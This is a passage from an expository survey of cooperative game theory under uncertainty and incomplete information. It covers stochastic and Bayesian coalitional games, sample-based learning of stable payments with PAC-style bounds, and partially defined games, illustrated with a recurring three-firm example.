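The core depends heavily on what counts as a better payment. Suijs and colleagues tried first-order stochastic dominance, which assumes only that players prefer more money to less. One random payment dominates another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to exceed that amount, and more likely for some amount. Most pairs of payments can't be ranked this way, so players can rarely agree that leaving is better, and the core becomes very large. In the technology example, it includes an agreement under which one technology owner bears all the risk and loses almost 3 on average, while the resource owner receives almost 6 for certain. The technology owner can't block this agreement, because accepting it gives a tiny chance of receiving something, so refusing doesn't dominate accepting.

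Ryzák and Černý (2024), in *Stochastic cooperative games of risk averse players*, used second-order stochastic dominance, which ranks two payments whenever all risk-averse people would agree on which is better, so it suits groups whose members are cautious to an unknown degree. For uniformly distributed values, they related the resulting core to the cores of two ordinary games. If both ordinary games have non-empty cores and one of them is convex, the stochastic game also has a non-empty core. The stochastic game can still have a non-empty core when these conditions don't hold.

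Another approach replaces each player's random payment with its certain equivalent, the fixed amount the player would accept instead. Suijs and Borm (1996), in *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs*, a sequel to the 1995 paper, required that adding a fixed sum to a payment raise its certain equivalent by the same amount. Each coalition then has a single value, the largest total of certain equivalents its members can reach by choosing a plan and sharing the risk. These values define an ordinary game, and the core of the stochastic game is non-empty if and only if the core of this ordinary game is non-empty. The certain equivalent can be, for example, the payment's average plus a multiple of its standard deviation, with a negative multiple for cautious players.

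Their result also lets the firms first share the risk as efficiently as possible and then choose the fixed amounts to make the agreement stable, instead of deciding both together. Risk is shared efficiently when every player who bears some would need the same payment to take on one more unit. If the firms are equally cautious and their caution doesn't depend on how much they already have, each should take a third of the swing. That is the second agreement in the table, and unless the firms are extremely cautious, it is stable when they sign it. It also pays each firm its Shapley value for whichever year occurs.

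Yet A and B would still leave in a bad year. To prevent this while keeping equal risk shares, the firms would have to lower C's average to 33⅓ or less. For example, d = (46, 41, 33) pays about (32.7, 27.7, 19.7) in a bad year, which no pair blocks.

Suijs and Borm (1999), in *Stochastic cooperative games*, defined a version of convexity for these games in terms of players' preferences and proved that every convex stochastic game has a non-empty core. Their proof constructs agreements that resemble marginal vectors.

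### Contracts judged at different times

Ieong and Shoham (2008), in *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, removed the restriction to a fixed part and a risk share. They give the example of a carpenter, a painter and a stonemason who want to build houses together, each knowing only their own skill. Everyone knows the probability of each possible state of the world, and each state has its own coalition values. A contract states what each player receives in each state, and it is feasible if it pays out no more than the coalition earns in every state. The players may learn about the state gradually, so Ieong and Shoham defined blocking at three points in time.

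Before anyone learns anything (ex ante), a coalition blocks a contract if it can write its own contract that every member prefers. If players care only about averages, a contract is stable exactly when its average payments are in the expected core, which doesn't limit how much payments vary between states. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, showed that the ex-ante core is unbounded whenever it is non-empty and there are at least two states. For example, the firms could add a side bet to any of the four agreements, with B paying A 1,000 in a good year and A paying B 1,000 in a bad one. The averages don't change, so the contract is still in the ex-ante core, although nobody would expect A to pay in a bad year.

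Ex post, when everyone knows the state, a coalition blocks a contract if its members could do better by themselves in at least one state. A contract is therefore stable only if its payments are in the core of every state's game. Grabisch and Lorenzini think this definition is unnatural, since only the state that occurred matters once people know it. But it is the right requirement for a contract that people sign in advance, since they don't know which state will occur. For the three firms, an ex-ante stable contract exists if the average total is at least 75, and an ex-post stable one only if the total is at least 75 in every year. With totals of 170 and 70, they could sign a contract that is stable ex ante, but under any contract some of them could do better by leaving in the year when the total is 70.

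Between these two moments (ex interim), some players may know more than others. Suppose the firms have signed the first agreement in the table, and B finds out early whether the year will be good. B suggests that A and B leave together, with A receiving 32 and B receiving 28. A doesn't know what sort of year it is, and 32 is less than the 45 it expects on average from staying. But A can infer that the year is bad, because B would receive 53.3 by staying in a good year and so wouldn't suggest leaving. In a bad year A would receive only 30 by staying, so it accepts.

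Ieong and Shoham therefore let players ignore the states in which someone else would reject the alternative, then repeat the reasoning until no more states can be ruled out. For players who care only about averages, the result is the same as if the members of the departing coalition pooled what they know. If only C learned the news early, the first agreement would be stable, because A and B would still compare 60 with an average of 85, and neither could gain by leaving with C even in a bad year.

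If players care only about their average reward, every ex-post stable contract is also ex-interim stable, and every ex-interim stable contract is also ex-ante stable. This can fail when players dislike risk, because a contract that nobody wants to leave in any state may still share risk badly.

### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Ieong and Shoham's contracts bind the players once they have signed. In *Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty*, Habis and Herings (2011) considered players who can discuss an agreement beforehand but can't commit to it until they know the state. In their example, two players earn 1 together in either of two equally likely states. Player 1 could earn 1 alone in the first state, and player 2 could earn 1 alone in the second. If both dislike risk, they would prefer to insure each other by taking ½ each in both states. But once the state is known, the player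 who can earn 1 alone would leave rather than accept ½, so the only stable agreement gives that player everything.

The same limit applies to any coalition that thinks of leaving. Habis and Herings count a departure as credible only if no smaller group inside the departing coalition would have a credible reason to break away in turn, either before or after the state becomes known. The weak sequential core is the set of agreements from which no coalition ever has a credible departure. They proved that an agreement belongs to it if and only if it meets two conditions:

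- In every state, the payments are in the core of that state's game.
- No coalition can choose, for every state, a division in the core of its own smaller game so that all its members are better off ex ante.

If the firms care only about averages, the first condition implies the second. A coalition that receives at least its own value in every state can't raise all its members' averages by leaving. So for these firms, only the last of the four agreements in the table is in the weak sequential core.

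The second condition is also needed when firms are cautious. Suppose they rank agreements by the average logarithm of their payments, which penalises low payments heavily. All three would then prefer (34, 26, 20) in a bad year and (56.8, 53, 50.2) in a good one to the last agreement in the table. A gives B a little more protection in a bad year and gets a larger payment in a good year. The new payments are stable in both years, so the firms could keep to them without a court. The last agreement in the table is therefore not in the weak sequential core.

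Sometimes no agreement meets both conditions. Habis and Herings give an example with three risk-averse players and two equally likely states, in which the only stable payments are (10, 130, 10) in the first state and (130, 10, 10) in the second. Players 1 and 2 can earn 140 together in either state, so they would rather leave and take 70 each. Neither could then do better alone, so the weak sequential core is empty.

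Habis and Herings proved that this can't happen if the game is convex in every state. In their proof, players are paid the marginal vector for the same order of arrival in every state. The result holds whether players seek risk or avoid it. They also showed that some weaker conditions, including exactness, are not enough. A game is exact if, for every coalition, some core division pays that coalition exactly its value.

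The theorem doesn't cover the three firms, because their game is not convex in a bad year. C adds 50 to A alone but only 20 to A and B together. The theorem would apply only if the total were at least 110 every year, but if the firms care only about averages, they have stable agreements for any totals of at least 75.

In *Stochastic bankruptcy games*, Habis and Herings study how to divide a bankrupt estate when its value is uncertain and the creditors' claims may vary too. Of the well-known division rules they tested, only constrained equal awards always gave an agreement in the weak sequential core. This rule pays every creditor the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they claim. With claims of 20, 50 and 80 on an estate of 100, for example, it pays 20, 40 and 40.

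### Players who disagree about the odds

Bossert, Derks and Peters (2005) studied games with two possible states without using probabilities. According to Grabisch and Lorenzini's survey, they judged an agreement by each coalition's slack in whichever state is worse for it, and rejected an agreement only if another one gave every coalition a larger worst-case slack. This test is too weak for the three firms, because it rejects none of the four agreements in the table, not even the one that pays A only 5. In a bad year, the pairs' slacks always add up to 10, so no change can raise all three.

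Grabisch and Lorenzini's own model, the Bel coalitional game, lets players have different and imprecise beliefs. A belief function can give weight to a set of states without dividing it among them. For example, a firm might put 0.3 on a good year, 0.3 on a bad year, and 0.4 on "one or the other". Players value payments with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that, for a belief function, counts the undivided weight at the worst outcome in the set. If the total is 160 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, the firm would value it at 0.3 × 160 + 0.7 × 80 = 104, below the 120 it would expect at even odds. A firm that put all its weight on "one or the other" would value the total at 80.

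This is cautious behaviour. In their survey, Grabisch and Lorenzini write that taking an expectation with a belief function induces a risk-loving attitude, and that taking it with a plausibility function induces a risk-averse one. For payments, their formula gives the reverse. The plausibility function in this example gives a good year a weight of 0.7, which values the total at 136. Their labels would fit if the amounts were costs, since undervaluing a cost is optimistic.

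The imprecision matters because people who disagree about exact odds will want to bet against each other. Suppose A thinks a good year has a 60% chance, B thinks 50%, and both care only about their average payoff. Both expect to gain from a bet in which B pays A 1 in a good year and A pays B 1.25 in a bad year. They can add another such bet to any contract and give C a small part of the gain, which all three prefer, so the ex-ante core is empty. Now suppose A believes only that the chance is between 50% and 70%, and B that it is between 40% and 60%. If their other payments are certain, no odds suit both of them, because each judges a bet by the probability in their own range that makes it look worst.

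In this model, a coalition blocks a contract if it has a feasible contract of its own that each member values more highly, given that member's beliefs. Grabisch and Lorenzini give no condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a contract to be stable when beliefs differ. When all players share one belief function, a contract is stable if, for every coalition, the members' valuations of their payments add up to at least the valuation of what the coalition could earn. If the shared belief is an ordinary probability distribution, this condition is also necessary, and a stable contract exists exactly when the expected core is non-empty.

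With the shared weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the firms value their payments under the last agreement in the table at 41, 34 and 29. Every pair has more than it could earn on its own, so the agreement is stable ex ante. But the agreement that gives A the whole swing is also stable ex ante, with valuations of 29, 40 and 35. Imprecise beliefs make the firms more cautious when they sign, but A and B would still have to check what they will receive in a bad year.

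## Setting payments from a fixed record of past coalitions

Writing a contract that varies with the outcome requires knowing what each coalition would earn in each state. A department head dividing bonuses knows much less. She has the total and a file of past projects that lists who took part in each and what the team earned. Nearly all possible teams are missing from the file, and she can't rerun old projects with different people.

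### One condition per past team

Balcan and colleagues at first proposed estimating v from the file and then dividing the total as if the estimate were correct. In a 2016 revision of the paper, Balcan and colleagues left out the estimate. Each past coalition Sⱼ puts one condition on the payments, and the head looks for the smallest total that meets all m of them:

minimise x(N) subject to x(Sⱼ) ≥ v(Sⱼ) for j = 1, …, m.

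This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly even with thousands of conditions. If the smallest total is less than v(N), she can divide the rest however she likes, since raising a payment never breaks a condition. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017) independently arrived at the same idea in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, but fixed the total at v(N) from the start.

The program also needs a minimum for each payment. Suppose the file on the three firms contains only AB, which earned 60, and AC, which earned 50. Paying A one more and B and C one less each leaves both pairs with the same amount but lowers the total for the three firms by one. Without a minimum, repeating this change could lower the total without limit. If each firm must receive at least the 0 it would earn alone, the smallest total is 60, for example (60, 0, 0) or (50, 10, 0), which leaves another 60 to hand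 out.

Skipping the estimate helps because stable payments can be much easier to find than v. In some games, every coalition either wins, earning 1, or loses, earning 0, and adding members never turns a win into a loss. Learning which coalitions win in such a game can take a number of records that grows exponentially with n. But if the core is non-empty, at least one player belongs to every winning coalition, so the head can share the reward among the people who were on every winning team in the file, without knowing which other teams would have won. Balcan and colleagues proved that payments for these games can be quick to compute and probably stable.

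### Why a fit to the past carries over

Suppose the head had fixed a division before she opened the file of 59 independent records. If more than 5% of coalitions from the same source would block that division, the chance that none of the 59 would block it is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if none of them blocks it, she can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future coalitions from that source would.

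This argument fails if she chose the payments to fit those same 59 records, because there are infinitely many divisions and one of them might fit by luck. She could avoid this by setting 59 records aside, choosing the payments from the rest, and then checking them against the ones she set aside. The check is valid however she chose the payments, but she can use it only once. If a coalition blocks and she adjusts the payments to satisfy it, she needs new records for the next check.

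The guarantee of Balkanski and colleagues covers payments fitted to the whole file. It works because divisions are not flexible enough to fit a long file by luck. To see this, write each record as n + 1 numbers: a 1 or 0 for each player, according to whether it took part, and then the coalition's value. The record of AB is (1, 1, 0, 60). For a record z, a division x gives the sum

x₁z₁ + … + xₙzₙ − zₙ₊₁ = x(S) − v(S),

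which is the coalition's slack. The coalition blocks when the sum is negative. Each division therefore cuts the space of possible records in two with a flat boundary through the origin, and all the blocking coalitions lie on one side. The two sides are half-spaces.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the usual measure of how flexible such a family of cuts is. It is the largest number of points that the cuts can separate in every possible way. For cuts through the origin in n + 1 dimensions, it is at most n + 1. Any n + 2 points z₁, z₂, … in that space are linearly dependent, so there are numbers aⱼ, at least one of them negative, for which the sum of all the aⱼzⱼ is zero. Suppose some cut put every point with a negative aⱼ on the blocking side, where slacks are negative, and all the others on the other side. Then the sum of each point's slack times its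 aⱼ would be positive, because the points with negative aⱼ contribute positive amounts and none of the others contributes less than zero. But this sum must be zero because the aⱼzⱼ sum to zero, so no cut can separate the points in this way.

The last step is a standard theorem of learning theory. Let δ be the blocking rate that the head will tolerate, and Δ the risk she accepts that the file is unrepresentative. For a family of cuts with VC dimension d, there is a constant c such that c(d + log(1/Δ))/δ² independent records are enough for the following to hold with probability at least 1 − Δ: for every cut in the family, the share of blocking coalitions in the file is within δ of their share in the source. Payments that meet every condition have no blocking coalitions in the file, so at most a share δ of new coalitions would block them. If the core is non-empty, payments that meet every condition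 and add up to v(N) must exist, because any core division is an example. The number of records needed is therefore of order

(n + log(1/Δ))/δ².

### How many records are enough

For 20 players, with δ and Δ both 0.05, this is 23/0.0025, or about 9,200, times the unknown constant c, and few departments have finished that many projects.

The head needs far fewer records if none of the recorded coalitions would block the payments. The number then grows roughly as 1/δ, as in the calculation with 59 records. The δ² comes from estimating a blocking rate that could take any value, as in an opinion poll.

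Jha and Zick (2019), in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts*, proved a general theorem that gives both rates. It covers any problem in which each observation either counts against a proposed solution or doesn't. The solution dimension d is the size of the largest set of observations for which, within a single game, the possible solutions can produce every pattern of "counts against" and "doesn't". There are universal constants α₁ and α₂ such that, with probability at least 1 − Δ:

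- With α₁(d + log(1/Δ))/δ² observations, the share that counts against a solution in the file is within δ of the true share, for every solution at once.
- With more than (α₂/δ)(d log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ)) observations, any solution that no observation in the file counts against has a true share of at most δ.

For example, one way to look for the largest of many hidden numbers is to draw some at random and take the largest drawn. Here d is 1, and by direct calculation the largest of 59 draws is in the top 5% with 95% confidence. For payments, Jha and Zick showed that d is at most n, so the second rate gives about 1,260 samples for 20 players, again multiplied by an unknown constant.

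The theorem doesn't guarantee that a solution that fits the whole file exists. For payments this is rarely a problem, because the head can compare what any division gives a past team with what that team earned. Finding a fit is harder in hedonic games, where there is no money to divide and players care only about who is in their group. A solution there is a partition of the players, which may include groups that nobody has observed.

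The conference version of Balkanski and colleagues' paper has δ instead of δ² in the bound, which for 20 players gives 460 times a constant. This bound lacks the log(1/δ) factor in the standard bound for an arbitrary rule that fits every record. Learning theorists can remove that factor for some rules. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) removes it for half-spaces, using the rule that leaves the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest points.

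Control engineers have a more useful result for the head, because it has no unknown constant. They often have to solve programs with more conditions than they can list, so they sample some conditions at random and solve the smaller program. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives the sufficient number of samples for a program with n variables as

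(2/δ)(log(1/Δ) + n),

which is 920 for 20 players. The paper states this for any solution that meets the sampled conditions, but in general the guarantee holds only for the program's optimal solution, as in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013). The head must therefore take the payments with the smallest total, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, before she hands out what is left.

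| Result | Records for 20 players | Payments covered |
|---|---|---|
| Balkanski and colleagues, with δ² | 9,200 × a constant | Any division, even one that some past teams would block |
| Jha and Zick, rate for a perfect fit | 1,260 × a constant | Any division that fits every record |
| Balkanski and colleagues, conference version | 460 × a constant | Printed for any division that fits every record |
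| *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* | 920 | The optimal solution of the sampled program |

Greater confidence requires relatively few additional past teams. Cutting Δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the number needed from 920 to about 1,080, while halving δ doubles the original 920. The table's first row is also useful if the head prefers a division that a few past teams would block, perhaps because it seems fairer. She can use the share of teams in the file that would block it to estimate how often future teams would.

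All these results require independent records, and those in project files rarely are. If the same four people worked together for fifty weeks in a row, the file has fifty entries, but she can learn little more from them than from one.

### A bound that grows with the logarithm of n

Balkanski and colleagues also proved a bound that depends on n only through its logarithm. They worked with costs instead of rewards. One of their examples is a phone that attributes battery use to its apps. Two apps that need the phone's location at the same moment can share one GPS reading, so together they use less battery than the total they would use separately. The phone has data only on the combinations of apps that happen to run. With costs, a coalition blocks if its members are charged more in total than the coalition would cost on its own, and the linear bound above applies with the signs reversed.

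The logarithmic bound allows a small overcharge. If ψ(S) is the total charge to coalition S and C(S) its cost alone, the requirement becomes (1 − ε)ψ(S) ≤ C(S) for all but a share δ of coalitions. The bound also depends on the spread τ, which is the largest coalition cost divided by the smallest. The sufficient number of records is

((1 − ε)/(εδ))² × τ² × (128 log(2n) + 8 log(2/Δ)).

The proof defines a coalition's overcharge as the amount by which its charge exceeds its cost, divided by the cost, or zero if the charge is below the cost. Charges that satisfy every coalition in the record have an average overcharge of zero on it. Balkanski and colleagues showed that the absolute values of the charges in any core division sum to at most twice the largest coalition cost, so they could restrict the search to charges within that limit. For charges limited in this way, the average overcharge on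 new coalitions exceeds the average on the record by at most a term of order τ√(log n / m). If the average overcharge is tiny, only a few coalitions can have a large one.

The logarithmic bound requires a very large number of records for any group of ordinary size. With 20 apps and ε, δ and Δ all 0.05, it gives about 72 million records even if every combination of apps costs the same, so that τ is 1, though there are only about a million combinations. At these settings, it requires fewer records than the engineers' formula only above roughly eight million players. The spread τ usually grows with the group as well. If the cost of a coalition is proportional to its size, τ equals n and the bound grows faster than n². The bound might still suit a very large group whose coalitions all cost nearly the same.

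### When the records demand more than there is to share

If the core is empty, the program's smallest total can exceed v(N). In the treasure game, any two of the three members earn 1 together, and all three together also earn 1. If the file contains all three pairs, the program gives each member ½, for a total of 1½. If the file contains only two pairs, the program can give 1 to the member they share and nothing to the others. This total equals v(N), so the head can't tell from it that the core is empty.

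If the smallest total payment that meets the recorded conditions is above v(N), the core is certainly empty, however few coalitions are on record, because any division in the core would meet all those conditions with a total of v(N). If the smallest total is at or below v(N), the core may or may not be empty.

The program's total exceeds v(N) by at most the cost of stability, because a subsidy of that size is enough to satisfy every coalition, including those in the file. The theorem of Balcan and colleagues, as printed, compares the total with the cost of stability alone, but their proof gives v(N) plus the cost of stability as the limit. The treasure game shows that v(N) is needed, because its cost of stability is ½ and a single recorded pair requires payments totaling 1.

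Random values can have the same effect as an empty core. The half-space proof allows a coalition to earn a different amount each time, because it treats each value simply as a recorded number. Suppose the pairs of firms have good and bad years, as before. A long file will include a good year for every pair, so the program requires payments that cover all the pairs' good-year values at once, as the robust core does. The smallest total that does this is again 15 more than the firms have. With a long enough file, the program protects every pair in the file against its best recorded year, which may be much more protection than the head wanted.

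Without a subsidy, she can keep the total at v(N) and choose the payments that make the largest shortfall in the file as small as possible, which is a least core computed from the sample. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) uses a quadratic version of this program to divide credit among software agents that learn as a team. In that paper, on the order of ((n + 2)log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ))/δ² records are enough, or about 27,600 for 20 players, ignoring the constant factor. The guarantee is also weaker, since it limits only the chance that a new coalition falls short by more than the common shortfall.

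### What no record can guarantee

Balkanski and colleagues proved that a large random file of past coalitions is not enough to find payments that satisfy every coalition, even approximately. This holds even if every coalition is equally likely to appear in the file, and even for costs that always have a non-empty core.

Suppose 100,000 customers fall into ten groups of 10,000. Each customer costs 1 to serve, but the total cost of serving members of one special group is capped at 5,500. A random coalition contains about 5,000 members of each group, with a standard deviation of about 50. The cap lowers a coalition's cost only if the coalition contains more than 5,500 members of the special group, which is ten standard deviations above the average. In practice, then, the cost of every coalition in the record equals its size, so the record contains no information about which group is special.

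Serving everyone costs 90,000 + 5,500 = 95,500. Some group must pay at least a tenth of this, 9,550, however the organiser divides it. If that group is the special one, its members could have been served alone for 5,500, at most about 58% of what they pay. With more groups and enough customers in each, this percentage can be brought arbitrarily close to 50%. So no method using uniform samples can guarantee that every coalition's own cost exceeds half of what it pays by a fixed margin.

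The factor of one half depends on measuring costs rather than savings. Without the discount, customers would each pay 1, or 100,000 in total, so the discount saves 4,500. The special group could save all of that by itself. If the organiser divides the savings without knowing which group is special, some group will receive 450 or less. If that is the special group, it gets at most a tenth of what it could have earned alone, and with more groups the fraction shrinks towards zero. So a random file gives no useful guarantee that holds for every coalition at once when dividing rewards.

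### Teams that never formed

Even with few players, the guarantee can miss the coalition that matters. Suppose again that the file on the three firms contains only AB and AC, perhaps because A finds the customers. The division (120, 0, 0) gives each of those pairs 120, so neither blocks it. If the source produces only AB and AC, the chance that a new coalition from it blocks the division is zero, however long the file. But the division gives B and C nothing, although they could earn 40 together.

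The head could avoid this division by choosing more carefully among those that fit, but some reasonable rules make matters worse. Suppose she gives the recorded pairs as much slack as possible. AB can have a slack of at most 60, and only if C receives nothing. For AC to have the same slack, A must receive at least 110, which leaves B and C at most 10 together, although they could earn 40 as a pair. If she also counts each firm's stand-alone value of 0 as a record, the best slack falls to 30. C then receives 30 and B between 30 and 40, which is enough to satisfy BC, but only by luck. If BC could earn 90 instead of 40, the file would be the same and the core would still be non-empty, but B and C would block every one of these divisions.

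Balcan and colleagues reply that past coalitions predict future ones. If B and C have never worked together in a long series of projects, they are unlikely to start now, and the head has little reason to pay to prevent it. This reply is fair when coalitions form by circumstance. Phone apps, for example, don't deliberately form coalitions, so next month's combinations will probably be much like last month's.

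A coalition's absence from the record is poor evidence that it won't form if someone other than the players chose the past teams. A company's project file lists the teams a manager put together, but any group of employees could resign to start its own business. Payments can also change which coalitions form. B and C may never have looked for work together because they were earning enough with A, and a division that pays them nothing gives them a reason to look.

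Players who search for a better deal can break up an agreed division even when the record covers every kind of coalition. With 20 players and all coalitions equally likely, a division that only 5% of coalitions would block still gives about 52,000 coalitions a reason to leave, and the agreement can break down if just one of them notices.

A mismatch does limited damage if the two sources are similar. Suppose no coalition is more than λ times as likely to threaten to leave as it is to appear in the file. Then the chance that a threatening coalition blocks is at most λδ. If BC makes up 1% of the file but a third of the threats, λ is at least 33, so with a δ of 5% the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. If BC sometimes threatens to leave but never appears in the file, no λ is large enough.

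*PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues, 2023) studies records without such gaps. It calls a source bounded if no coalition is more than λ times as likely to appear as any other. In hedonic games where players judge a group by the member they like least, no method can find probably stable partitions for every source, but the paper gives one that works for bounded sources.

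The head could obtain a bounded source by assigning people to teams entirely at random, but this would give her few records of small teams. She needs those most, because two people who get on well are probably much more likely to resign together than a particular group of ten. With 20 staff, about 96% of random teams have between 6 and 14 members. Only 190 of the million or so possible teams are pairs, so a file of 920 random teams would contain a pair only about 15% of the time.

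Sometimes a coalition is missing because it can't form. If B and C can only work together through A, then BC can't break away, and (120, 0, 0) really is stable, even though it looks unfair. *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions* (Igarashi, Sliwinski and Zick, 2019) studies hedonic games in which only groups connected through a network of acquaintances can form. If the network has no cycles, a modest number of records is enough to find a probably stable partition, even if the network is unknown. If it has even one cycle, there is some source of records from which no method can succeed. The paper also recounts Gabrielle Demange's result that, in games with payments, the core is never empty when the network has no cycles. In the treasure game, for example, if two of the members can't work together, giving everything to the third is stable.

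The three firms' network has a cycle if B and C can deal with each other directly as well as through A, and no cycle otherwise. The file looks the same in both cases, so the head has to find out whether they can deal directly some other way, for instance by asking B and C whether they could work together and roughly what they would earn.

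## Estimating missing coalition values and tracing the errors into payments

The department head can estimate the value of a team that has never formed by asking B and C. She can also predict the missing values from her file, then divide the reward as if the predictions were correct. She wouldn't need predictions if she fitted the payments directly to the file, but she can't compute a Shapley value without a figure for every coalition, and she may also want to know which groups have the most to gain by leaving.

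### Learnable families of games

The head can't use records of 900 teams to estimate the values of the other million without assuming something about how teams earn money. Balcan and colleagues therefore choose a family of games in advance and look for a game in it that matches every record. They call the family efficiently learnable if a method can use a manageable number of records and amount of computing to find a game that will probably give the right value for nearly all new coalitions from the same source.

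Induced subgraph games are learnable. In these games, each pair of players has a fixed amount, and a coalition earns the sum of the amounts for the pairs inside it. With 20 players there are 190 unknown amounts. Each recorded coalition value gives one linear equation in them, so a computer can quickly find amounts that fit the records.

The assumed family of games has to be correct, though. Suppose the file has AB at 60, AC at 50 and all three firms at 120, and the head assumes an induced subgraph game. The only such game that matches the file gives BC 10, but BC would really earn 40. If she had known that, she would have seen that the pairs' values add up to 150 instead of 120, so no game in this family fits. Without BC's value, she can't tell from the file that her model is wrong, because it fits perfectly.

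In a network flow game, the players are links in a network, such as pipes between a gas field and a city, and a coalition's value is the most gas its pipes can carry. If every record is a single path from the field to the city, the game is learnable. A path carries as much as its narrowest pipe, so the head can estimate each pipe's capacity as the largest flow on any recorded path that includes it. No estimate exceeds the pipe's true capacity, and every pipe on a recorded path gets an estimate at least as large as that path's flow, so the estimates reproduce every record. Each estimate is either zero or the true capacity of some pipe, so with n pipes there are at most (n + 1)ⁿ possible sets of estimates. When there are K possible sets, (1/ε)log(K/δ) records are enough, where ε is the share of wrong predictions she will accept and δ is the risk of an unrepresentative file. With 20 pipes and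 5% for both ε and δ, that is about 1,280 records.

If the records can contain any set of pipes, the problem becomes too hard to compute. Balcan and colleagues consider a chain of stages in which each firm has a pipe at every stage, so the flow equals the capacity of the weakest stage. Any logical formula made of clauses, such as "(x or y) and (not x or z)", can be written as such a chain. Each clause becomes a stage where only the players it names have pipes with any capacity, so the flow is zero exactly when some clause has none of its players present. A fast method for matching flows would therefore also quickly find formulas that match true-or-false examples. That is possible only if NP = RP, which computer scientists doubt.

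| Family | What a coalition earns | Efficiently learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Induced subgraph | The sum of fixed amounts for its pairs | Yes |
| Weighted voting | 1 if its members' weights reach a threshold | Yes |
| Threshold task | The value of the best task whose threshold its weights reach | Yes, with a fixed number of tasks |
| Network flow | The largest flow through its links | Only from records of single paths |
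| Vector weighted voting | 1 if it wins several weighted votes at once | No, even with two votes |
| Marginal contribution nets | The sum of the rules it satisfies, such as "7 if 1 and 2 are in and 3 is out" | No |
| Simple games | 1 or 0 | No |

Simple games are hard to estimate because they can require so many records, as Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed in 2006. With 20 players, there are 184,756 coalitions of ten members. None of these contains another, so any combination of wins and losses among them is possible, even if adding members never turns a win into a loss. Someone who had seen the outcomes of 100,000 of them could not deduce any of the other 84,756.

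The other negative results concern computing time and apply only to methods that must return a game from the same family. A method that can predict with another kind of function might still do well in those cases. Using another kind of function would not help on simple games, because the outcomes missing from the method's records could still be anything.

### Bounds on the values nobody has seen

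The head may know something more general about her game, such as that it is convex. This gives her a range for each missing value instead of a single prediction.

Stephen Willson, who introduced partially defined games in 1993, proposed a Shapley value that uses only the known values. According to *Two Approaches to Estimate the Shapley Value for Convex Partially Defined Games* (2023), this value equals the ordinary Shapley value with every unknown value set to zero, and that choice is poorly justified. If the value of BC is unknown, the three firms would receive about (58.3, 33.3, 28.3) instead of (45, 40, 35). B and C would lose a combined 13.3 only because they have never worked together without A.

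Masuya and Inuiguchi (2016), in *A fundamental study for partially defined cooperative games*, worked out the range of possible values for an unknown coalition S in superadditive games, where separate coalitions never lose by merging. S is worth at least the most it could earn by splitting into separate groups with known values. To find the upper limit, they take each known coalition T that contains S, subtract the least that the rest of T could earn from T's value, and use the smallest result. In the three-firm example, each firm earns 0 alone and all three together earn 120, so BC could be worth anything from 0 to 120. A division that is stable in every case must therefore give B and C the whole 120. One such division is (0, 65, 55), which pays A nothing because B and C might be able to earn 120 without it.

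Convexity narrows the range considerably. In a convex game, C can't add more to B alone than the 60 it adds to A and B. B alone earns 0, so BC is worth at most 60. (The same argument with B joining A and C gives a weaker limit of 70.) The division (45, 40, 35) pays B and C a total of 75, which is more than they could earn together, so they have no reason to leave.

Černý (2022), in *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games*, defined two versions of the core for such ranges. The strong core contains the divisions that are stable for every possible completion of the game, and the weak core contains those that are stable for at least one. When the value of BC is unknown in the three-firm game, the strong core contains every split of 120 that gives A at most 60, B at most 70 and C at most 60. This is the robust core again, except that the uncertainty about BC comes from missing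 information rather than from good and bad years. The division (120, 0, 0) is in the weak core, because BC might be worth nothing, but not in the strong core.

The firms can also use the range to work out how much a wrong guess would cost each of them. Each extra unit of value for BC lowers A's Shapley value by 1/3 and raises B's and C's by 1/6 each. As BC's value goes from 0 to 60, A's Shapley value falls from 58.3 to 38.3. All of these Shapley divisions are in the strong core, so any guess between 0 and 60 gives a stable division, and the firms would disagree only about which is fair.

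*Two Approaches to Estimate the Shapley Value for Convex Partially Defined Games* gives a rule for settling such arguments when the players know the value of every coalition up to some size. Each player gets the smallest Shapley value it could have, and the players share what is left equally. For the three firms, the smallest values are 38.3, 33.3 and 28.3, which leaves 20 to share, so the rule gives (45, 40, 35). This matches the true Shapley value only because BC's true value happens to be two-thirds of its maximum.

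The players may prefer other guesses. In *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games*, Úradník, Sychrovský and colleagues (2024) assume that each player claims the largest Shapley value that any completion gives it, either from optimism or as a bargaining tactic. A would assume that BC is worth nothing, while B and C would assume that it is worth as much as possible. If the firms know only that the game is superadditive, they claim 58.3, 53.3 and 48.3, which total 40 more than they have. If they also know that it is convex, the excess falls to 20.

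How much convexity helps depends on which values are known. Černý, Bok and colleagues (2020) found in *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games* that when the players know only the grand coalition's value and what each earns alone, convexity gives the same ranges as superadditivity. Each pair of firms could then be worth up to 120. Guaranteeing each pair that much would require the three pairs' payments to total 360, but they can total only 240, so the strong core is empty.

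Stand-alone values can matter as much as the values of pairs. In *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games*, Černý and Grabisch (2023) studied what a player can infer if it knows only the values of the coalitions it belongs to, as when competing firms reveal their plans only to their partners. Here, A would know the values of AB, AC and ABC but not what B or C could earn alone. A couldn't rule out a convex game in which B alone earns 60, C alone 50, and the two together 120, so that A adds nothing to any coalition. The limit of 60 on BC depends on knowing that B earns nothing by itself.

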